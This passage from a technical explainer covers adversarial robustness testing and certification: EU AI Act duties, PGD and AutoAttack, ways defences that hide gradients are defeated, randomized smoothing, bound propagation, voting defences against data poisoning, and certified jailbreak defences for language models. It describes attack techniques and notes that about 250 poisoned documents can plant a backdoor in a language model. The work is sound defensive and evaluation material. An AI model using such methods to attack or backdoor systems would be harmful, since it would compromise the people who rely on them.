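The owner of a mail agent can choose a failure rate freely, but owners of some other systems have legal duties. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its Article 15 covers high-risk systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The recruiter's CV-screening system would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary mail agent probably wouldn't.

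Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to unintentional errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for resistance to deliberate attacks. Machine-learning researchers call both robustness. The Act's requirements on adversarial inputs are therefore in the paragraph on cybersecurity, which also covers data poisoning and model poisoning.

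The two paragraphs set different standards. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers asked for less against attacks because providers have less control over them. This is a sensible reason not to demand perfection, but attacks call for a larger margin than accidents do. The difference may matter little in practice, since protection against attacks must also be appropriate to the risks. The Act allows for some remaining risk and requires the provider to keep it at an acceptable level, but does not give a number for that level.

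Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, such as large language models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. It is unclear whether "adequate" is a lower standard than "appropriate", but Nolte and colleagues note that the French and German versions use the same word in both articles, which suggests that it is not. They found no requirement in Article 55 for resistance to accidental disturbance.

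Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late.

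### What the standards leave open

Those standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria a provider can check. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

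Robustness now has its own project, Part 5 of the draft standard prEN 18229, although many readers will look for the rules in Part 2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's register, says the project began on 4 August and shows no draft. Part 2 was still titled "Accuracy and robustness" in February 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as "Transparency". DIN still lists it under the old title, but the summary there describes transparency. For deliberate attacks, the more relevant document is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, which Portail Qualité listed as still under development.

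The ISO/IEC 24029 series is further along, but it deals only with neural networks. Part 1 gives background on existing methods, and Part 2, from 2023, covers mathematical proofs of robustness. Part 3, on statistical testing, is closest to the mail company's problem. National bodies were due to finish voting on its draft on 27 April 2026. The draft (ISO, 2025) requires the organisation to describe the conditions in which the system will work and the disturbances it should withstand, and to set and justify a threshold before the assessment. The threshold can be the largest acceptable drop in performance, the largest share of failed test cases, or the highest acceptable probability of a failure. The company's 0.01% is a limit on the share of failed cases. The draft's instructions for setting thresholds give no figures and refer the user to the task, the context and good practice.

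The draft also lets an organisation that sets no threshold at the start set one during development, taking account of a "baseline performance evaluation". This is a weakness, because the organisation could measure first and then choose a limit the system already meets. Suppose 2% of hostile messages hijack the mail agent in early tests. A limit of 3% would let the agent pass, with 20 hijacks a year. The company avoided this by first deciding how much harm it could bear and then calculating the limit from that.

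ETSI TS 104 223, published by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute in 2025, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. These include threat modelling and security testing, but no maximum attack success rate.

Official guidance sometimes specifies how much interference to test. For the system that detects false reports, AESIA describes a test that randomly changes 5% of the words in each complaint. A provider could copy this test, but random changes simulate accidental errors. Someone who wanted the system to dismiss a true complaint would choose which words to change.

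## Finding the smallest input change that causes an error

A tester measures how much change an image classifier tolerates by searching for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. The same method works for sound recordings, files and any other input where the tester can measure the size of a change. The result depends on how the tester measures size, and even more on how good the search is.

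### Measuring the size of a change

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. A sound recording is also a list of numbers, often 16,000 or more per second. Besides ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, testers use a fourth measure of changes to these lists, ℓ1. The last column below applies all four measures to the stop-sign classifier, whose input image has 10,000 pixels and whose score of 300 the attacker must reduce to zero.

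| Measure | Definition | Smallest change that removes the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels changed | 118 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of all the changes | 30,000 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of their squares | 300 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one pixel | 3 |

Changing any pixel's brightness by one step moves the score by 0.01, so the attacker always needs 30,000 steps in total. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit spreads them evenly over the image. One with an ℓ0 limit concentrates them on as few pixels as possible, and needs at least 118 pixels because none can change by more than 255 steps. The right measure depends on the attack. ℓ0 suits a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot, and ℓ∞ suits a faint pattern added to an uploaded picture, which changes many pixels slightly.

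Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 steps appears as 8/255, or about 0.031. A change that is within the limit on one measure can exceed the limit on another. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 forbids that change but allows an attacker to change a single number by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids.

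For a file, the size of the change may be measured by the number of strings or bytes added. For example, the smallest change to the ransomware file that caused an error was the addition of 175 strings.

In general, if *f* is the model, *x* an input and *y* its correct answer, the smallest damaging change is

d(*x*) = the minimum of ‖*δ*‖ over all changes *δ* for which *x* + *δ* is a valid input and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*

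where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change by the chosen measure. If the model already gets *x* wrong, d(*x*) is zero.

### From one input to a test set

Suppose five test images have smallest damaging changes of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9. The classifier gets the first image wrong without any change, so its clean accuracy is 80%. An attacker who can make changes of up to size 2 also causes an error on the second image, which lowers accuracy to 60%. This figure, called robust accuracy, is the share of inputs whose smallest damaging change exceeds the attacker's limit. The median smallest change is 3. Testers often prefer the median to the mean because one unusually resistant image hardly affects it.

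Measured performance under attack also depends on which inputs are counted. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation of a software library for testing models, distinguishes "robust" performance, calculated on all inputs, from "adversarial" performance, calculated only on those the model got right before the attack. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 760 of those correctly after it, its robust performance is 76% and its adversarial performance is 80%.

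Testers plot a model's accuracy against attack strength, the size of the input change they allow, because a model that does well at strength 2 may do far worse at strength 3. When they can only query the model, they can plot accuracy against the number of queries instead.

Take an invented classifier with 95% accuracy when nobody changes its inputs, 80% at strength 2 and 60% at strength 4. Its owner requires 75%. Assuming that accuracy falls in a straight line between the last two points, it reaches 75% a quarter of the way from 80% to 60%, so the tolerance is

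2 + (80 − 75) / (80 − 60) × 2 = 2.5

If the owner expects attacks of up to strength 2, the margin is 0.5. This assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line between strengths 2 and 4. Accuracy might instead drop to 61% just above 2, or stay near 80% until just below 4, so the tester should run further tests around 2.5.

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, proposed a measure that averages over many strengths. Expected viable performance is the area under the accuracy curve from zero up to the strength at which accuracy first falls below the requirement:

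EVP = ∫ *a*(*ε*) d*ε*, from *ε* = 0 to *ε* = *D*

Here *a*(*ε*) is the accuracy at strength *ε*, and *D* is the tolerance. In the example, the part from 0 to 2 has an average height of 0.875 and contributes 1.75. The part from 2 to 2.5 has an average height of 0.775 and contributes about 0.39, for a total of 2.14. The paper's approximation counts any accuracy below the requirement as zero, and with three measured points it gives 2.55. The approximation's error shrinks as the tester measures at more strengths, and McCoppin and colleagues recommend intervals of at most 0.1 by the ℓ2 measure.

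Tolerance and expected viable performance can rank two models differently. Suppose a second classifier starts at 78% and falls in a straight line to 75% at strength 2.7. Its tolerance is higher than the first classifier's, but its expected viable performance is lower, at 2.07, because it is less accurate at low strengths. Expected viable performance treats every strength as equally likely, which is reasonable for accidental disturbances whose size nobody can predict. But an attacker will normally use the greatest strength available. If attackers can reach 2.6, the second classifier meets the requirement and the first does not, so tolerance is the better figure for a security requirement.

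The required accuracy can change which model looks best. McCoppin and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with three that had been trained on adversarial inputs, a method called adversarial training. The ordinary model scored best when the required accuracy was above about 95%. A model trained against small changes scored best between 85% and 95%, and models trained against larger changes scored best at lower requirements.

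### Projected gradient descent

The stop-sign classifier's weights show the attacker which way to change each pixel. A real network has no such simple list, but anyone with its weights can compute a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel affects the output. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, follows this gradient in small steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes the step for an ℓ∞ limit as

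*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)) )

The loss *L* measures how badly the model does on the correct answer *y*. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit *ε*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, with respect to every pixel.
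3. Keep only its sign, and move each pixel by a step of size *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which moves any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to it. Also keep every pixel between black and white.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then start again from other random points. Count the image as an error if any run makes the model give a wrong answer.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. The random start puts it at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the brightness moves to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings it back to 108.

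Durgule used three random starts and took 20 steps from each, with each step a quarter of the limit. The steps add up to five times the limit, enough to cross the full allowed range two and a half times. For an ℓ2 limit, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change until it fits.

PGD works within a fixed limit, so the tester has to repeat it at different limits to find the smallest change that causes an error. If it causes an error at a limit of 8 but not at 4, the tester tries 6 and keeps narrowing the range. Other attacks search for the smallest change directly. Files need a different search because a string can't be partly added. The tester tries permitted edits and keeps those that lower the score.

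### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

An attack that misses the smallest damaging change makes a model look more tolerant than it is. Such failures are easy to cause by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some of them to the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a classifier gives one class a score of 5 and the other a score of 0, giving them probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answers, because the same class still has the highest score. But the second probability falls to about 10^−217, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, so PGD never moves from its starting point and the tester records the model as robust.

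Croce and Hein found a real classifier with this problem. It kept 79.67% accuracy under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD's estimate of its robustness much more accurate. Another model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack but 0% under the full set.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three other ways a defence can spoil the gradient, and how an attacker can get around each. A defence might round every brightness value to a multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can still round the image but compute the gradient as if rounding had not changed it. If a defence changes the image at random, one gradient is unreliable,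 so the attacker averages many. If it passes the image through a long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to zero or become enormous, so the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing. Testers can look for them with simple checks:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Use more steps | A one-step attack causes more errors than one with many steps |
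| Remove the limit on the change | Accuracy stays above 0%, although the attacker can now replace the whole image |
| Attack without gradients | This causes more errors than an attack that uses the weights |
| Try 100,000 or more random changes | Some cause errors that the gradient attack missed |
| Raise the limit | Accuracy does not fall |

A model can pass all five checks and still seem robust only because the attack was weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some misleading gradients produce none of them. With a badly chosen step size, PGD levels off at too high an accuracy, however many steps it runs. A smooth loss curve during the attack is not evidence of robustness either. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000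 images of clothing per model and found similar loss curves in models with substantially different accuracy under attack.

Published defences have often failed for these reasons. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at one leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for the specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen defences that had been tested this way. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

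The pattern has continued. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in a defence whose gradients looked meaningful to people. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews two cases from 2025. In one, researchers found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, produces misleading gradients under some settings. The other concerned defences that use an image-generating model to clean each input. Their apparent robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

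### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings so that testers don't have to make the choices they most often get wrong. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with a step of twice the limit and halve it when progress slows. One uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random trials per image and uses no gradients.

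AutoAttack counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack causes errors on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 60. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack alone, 70% under the second alone, and 40% when errors from either attack count.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and say researchers should also use adaptive attacks.

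RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack with the same data and limits for every model. It restricts entry to models without randomness or an internal optimisation loop, since defences with these features often only make gradient attacks harder. It also accepts results from outside researchers who find a better attack, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. These are some of RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255:

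| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Current leader, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The leading model is a large network whose training included 300 million synthetic images, but it is still wrong on more than a quarter of the photographs after changes that are hard to see. If its owner required 75% accuracy, its tolerance would be below 8 steps. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model's accuracy is 75.22% without an attack and 42.66% under one.

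MeanSparse has the highest accuracy when models are tested only with AutoAttack, but its accuracy falls to 73.10% when an attacker replaces part of its gradient computation with an approximation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks it first, based on the older AutoAttack figure. Bunzel's July 2026 survey covered 98 robust models on this CIFAR-10 track, none published after 2024, so the best listed result is about two years old.

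Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of these 98 models was, on average, 12 points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of the gap arises because they use weaker network designs. For the 41 models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of the same design, the gap was about 8 points. An owner who sets a minimum for useful work, as the mail company did, has to check that a more tolerant model still meets it.

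A model's leaderboard rank reflects its resistance to only one kind of change. Talluri describes how Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below random guessing. If attackers can rotate an image or put a sticker on it, the system's owner needs a separate curve for each kind of change, and the lowest curve determines the tolerance.

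### Unreliable tools and upper estimates

Even a well-chosen attack can perform poorly because of how it is implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close its accuracy curve came to the lowest curve produced by all the attacks together, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, the form of PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester who used the ART version would have overestimated the tolerance without making any visible mistake.

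Many of the tools are also ageing. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 public projects and found only five active on 21 January 2026. Developers had archived one, and the other 22 had received no changes to their main code for 180 days. Those 22 included CleverHans, which more than 6,400 users had marked as a favourite. An inactive tool may still work, but it won't include newer attacks. A test report should therefore name the tool, its version and the attack's settings. Testers should also first run the tool on a model whose accuracy under attack is already known.

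Careful testing reduces these errors, but the measured tolerance is still an upper estimate, because a better attack could find a smaller change unless a mathematical proof rules it out. The true accuracy curve for a given set of test images therefore lies on or below the measured one.

A better attack could easily erase the invented classifier's margin. Its accuracy at strength 2 was 80%, and its owner required 75%. If a better attack lowered that accuracy by 6 points, to 74%, the tolerance would fall from 2.5 to about 1.9, and the classifier would no longer meet the requirement against the attacks its owner expects. AutoAttack lowered the published figures by more than 10 points for about a quarter of the models Croce and Hein tested.

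## Proving a minimum tolerance

A mathematical proof gives a certified bound, an amount of interference below which no attack can change the model's answer, even one invented later. The model's true tolerance lies between this bound and the higher estimate from an attack test.

Suppose somebody proves that the invented classifier with a measured tolerance of 2.5 keeps its accuracy above the required 75% for attacks up to strength 1.2. Its tolerance is then between 1.2 and 2.5. Its owner expects attacks of up to strength 2, so its margin is between −0.8 and 0.5, and the owner still can't tell whether the classifier is good enough. If the owner expected attacks of strength 1 at most, the proof would show that it is.

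For a very simple model, the two figures are equal. The stop-sign classifier's score is a weighted sum, so the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error is the score divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That is 300/√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 300, the same change the attacker needed. Real networks have no such formula, so researchers mostly use one of two methods.

### Randomized smoothing

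The first method makes many noisy copies of an input and has the model vote on them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much an attacker must change the input to alter the result of the vote. Their procedure for one image is:

1. Make 100 copies and add random noise to every number in each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Note which class the model gives most often.
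2. Make a much larger set of new noisy copies, 100,000 in their experiments, and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit *p* for the class's true share of the vote. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is too high in at most 0.1% of such calculations.
4. If *p* is above one half, certify the radius *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise give no answer.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. The general formula for the radius is *σ*/2 × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)), where *q* is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Step 4 gets its shorter formula by treating all the other classes as one, which makes *q* the whole remaining share, 1 − *p*.

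Suppose *σ* is 0.5, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the model classifies 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies as a stop sign. The lower limit is about 0.90, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this radius covers a change of 163 brightness steps to one of the 3,072 numbers, or 2.9 steps to all of them. It does not cover a change of 8 steps to every number, which has an ℓ2 size of 1.74.

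The proof is based on the worst model that could have produced these votes. When an attacker changes the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst model, the boundary between "stop sign" and everything else is flat and at right angles to that movement. If 90% of the cloud is on the stop-sign side, the boundary is 1.28*σ* from the cloud's centre, and the attacker must move the centre that far before half the copies are on the other side. Fooling any other model with the same votes takes at least as large a change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

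The number of copies also limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all receive the same answer, the true share could still be slightly below 100%. Its lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/1,000) = 0.9931, so with *σ* at 0.5 the maximum radius is 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23, even if the true share is 100%. With 100,000 copies all receiving the same answer, the maximum rises only to 1.91.

A larger *σ* allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With *σ* at 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of photographs right, and 49% were both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With *σ* at 1, it got 44% right, and 12% were both right and certified to a radius of 3.

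Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the vote was then too close to give an answer for 12% of photographs. An attacker can push the vote towards a tie, so the owner has to decide what the system does when it gets no answer. The owner also has to keep the noisy copies in the deployed system, because the guarantee applies to the vote, and the model on its own may be as fragile as before.

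### Propagating bounds through a network

The second method starts from the range of values that each input could take under attack. It then calculates the range that each neuron could produce, layer by layer through to the output, without random sampling.

Suppose an invented network reads one brightness value, *x*, and has two neurons:

*u* = max(0, *x* − 4)

*v* = max(0, 20 − *x*)

score = 2*u* + *v* − 17

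The system reports a stop sign if the score is above zero. At *x* = 10, *u* is 6, *v* is 10 and the score is 5. If an attacker can change *x* by up to 1, it lies between 9 and 11, so *u* is at least 5 and *v* at least 9. The score is then at least 10 + 9 − 17 = 2, which proves that the answer can't change.

If the attacker can change *x* by 2, *u* is at least 4 and *v* at least 8, and the lower bound is 8 + 8 − 17 = −1. This negative bound doesn't show whether an attack exists. *u* reaches its lowest value when *x* is 8 and *v* when *x* is 12, and *x* can't be both. Simple ranges don't capture this connection between neurons, and in a deep network the bounds become less precise with each layer.

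One remedy is to split the range of inputs. For *x* between 8 and 10, the score is at least 8 + 10 − 17 = 1, and for *x* between 10 and 12 it is at least 12 + 8 − 17 = 3. Both are above zero, so the answer is safe for changes of up to 2, compared with the 1 that can be proved using plain ranges without a split. Another remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of plain ranges. While both neurons are above zero, the score is *x* − 5, so its minimum for *x* between 8 and 12 is 3. The score falls to zero at *x* = 5, where an attack succeeds, so the smallest damaging change is 5.

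### What verification tools can handle

The best tools combine both remedies and run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen tools on problems that each consist of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Of those, it proved the property for 1,982 and found an input that violates it for the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

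The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million weights, though in some of them the attacker could change only one pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These had at most 76,000 weights, and the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

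The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of those problems. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack could succeed, so a faulty tool that reported a proof every time would have done as well. Verification tools, like other software, contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as the groups that verify conventional software already do.

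For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method intended to make them easier to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are the four that classify CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Largest change per number | Network | No attack | Proved | Unresolved | True accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
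| 2 steps | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| 8 steps | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| 8 steps | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

The upper figure in the last column is the sum of the proved and unresolved images. At 2 steps, the wide network may be the more robust of the two, but the tool could prove less about it. The unresolved images alone took about 35 days of computing across all six classifiers.

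At 8 steps the gap almost closes, but these networks are much less accurate than ones built without proofs in mind. The leading model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same limit. A better attack could lower the 73.71%, while no attack can lower the 35.49%. But it would have to cut the leading model's measured accuracy under attack by more than half to bring it below that of the provable network.

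### Small changes and realistic attacks

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that people can't see. They also limit the size of a change by only one measure, so an attacker can use a different measure or rotate the picture. Outsiders who can see the certificates learn where not to look for adversarial inputs, so the owner should keep them private.

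Their main objection is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, not the distance to an error, since the model may already be wrong. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign by 1.5, so that the model classifies it as a speed limit sign. The altered picture can have its own certified radius of 0.64, so a system that accepts certified answers would accept this wrong answer.

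This objection is correct, but it depends on how much the attacker can change the picture. If the limit is 0.5, the original lies within 0.64 of whatever picture arrives, so the model would have given the original the same answer. A certificate can't show that attackers will stay within the limit, so it is useful to an owner who has some other reason to believe they will.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates for small changes as a minimal requirement in security-critical uses (ℓp is the general name for measures such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞). An attacker who can rotate a picture can also alter its pixels slightly, so a model that fails under the slight change isn't safe from that attacker. The paper also argues that proofs end the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. They do so only for the changes they cover, but that is still very useful given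 how many published defences have failed. An owner who has proved that a model withstands one class of changes can spend the testing budget on rotations, stickers and other changes the proof doesn't cover. Cullen and colleagues worry that owners will neglect other protections, which is a good reason for anyone reporting a guarantee to state the measure, the radius and the share of inputs certified.

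### Voting over training data

Proofs can also bound the effect of poisoned training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part using only that sample's contents. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by the number of parts and uses the remainder. An attacker who inserts or removes one sample therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

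Suppose 250 models vote on a file, 161 for "harmful" and 89 for "harmless". Each inserted sample can at most move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 72 by 2. After 35 insertions the vote is at worst 126 to 124, and the answer stands. A 36th could produce a tie, which the method breaks in favor of the class with the lower number. The guarantee is therefore

⌊(161 − 89 − *t*)/2⌋

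where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 35 or 36, so any 35 inserted samples leave the answer unchanged. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands 17 altered samples.

More models allow a larger lead, but each then learns from less data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, 3,000 models reached 93.36% accuracy, and at least half the test images were classified correctly and certified against 509 insertions or removals. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 photographs, 50 models reached 70.16% accuracy, and the same guarantee covered 9 changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the guarantee to 5 changes, because the weaker models disagreed more often. Training took about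 75 minutes of computing for 50 models and 145 minutes for 250, and the models can be trained in parallel.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and take labels only from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 such models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got 89.02% accuracy and certified at least half the test images against 392 changed labels.

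*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the certified amounts by using each sample in several models in a planned way. There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that their models learn from as little data as possible.

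*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors created through poisoned data. It doesn't protect against an attacker who tampers with the finished models. Voting would also be extremely expensive for language models. In one experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Certifying an answer against that many would take at least 500 language models, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the data, because the number of poisoned documents the guarantee covers can't exceed half the number of models.

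### Certificates for language models

The 2026 verification competition included 1,080 problems about text, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. The task in each was to determine whether a classifier gives the right answer throughout a region containing many rewordings of one sentence. It did in 418 cases and did not in 662. But the classifiers had only about 4,000 weights, and the proofs did not cover the language model that had turned each sentence into a list of numbers.

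For complete language models, researchers have mostly adapted smoothing. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an adversarial prompt always fails once *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. It instead assumes that, after *k* changes, the attack fails with at least a stated probability. This weaker assumption is more realistic, but the probability comes from experiments with known attacks, so a new attack that is less sensitive to altered characters could invalidate the guarantee.

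*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by making copies of the prompt, removing random parts of each, and calculating how many copies an attacker could have affected. In a hypothetical example, each copy keeps 20 of a message's 100 words. If an attacker replaces 2 words, the chance that a copy contains neither replaced word is 80/100 × 79/99, or about 64%. The attacker can therefore affect at most about 36% of the votes. If at least 87% of the copies of the original message led to a refusal, more than half will still lead to one after the attack.

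A model usually does badly when most of a prompt is missing, so Cheng and colleagues also trained theirs to cope with the gaps. On Llama-3, a language model from Meta, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model still scored 94.1% on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that change characters. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is not a proved limit. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses whole conversations instead of single prompts.

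A guarantee of this kind holds only if the attacker starts from a given text and changes a limited amount of it. It works against an attacker who replaces a few words in a request that the model would otherwise refuse, but not against the fraudster who writes to the mail agent, because the fraudster composes the whole email. A certified radius of a few words covers hardly any of the wordings the fraudster could use, so the agent's owner still depends on attack tests and on safeguards outside the model.

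## Testing language models and agents against hostile text

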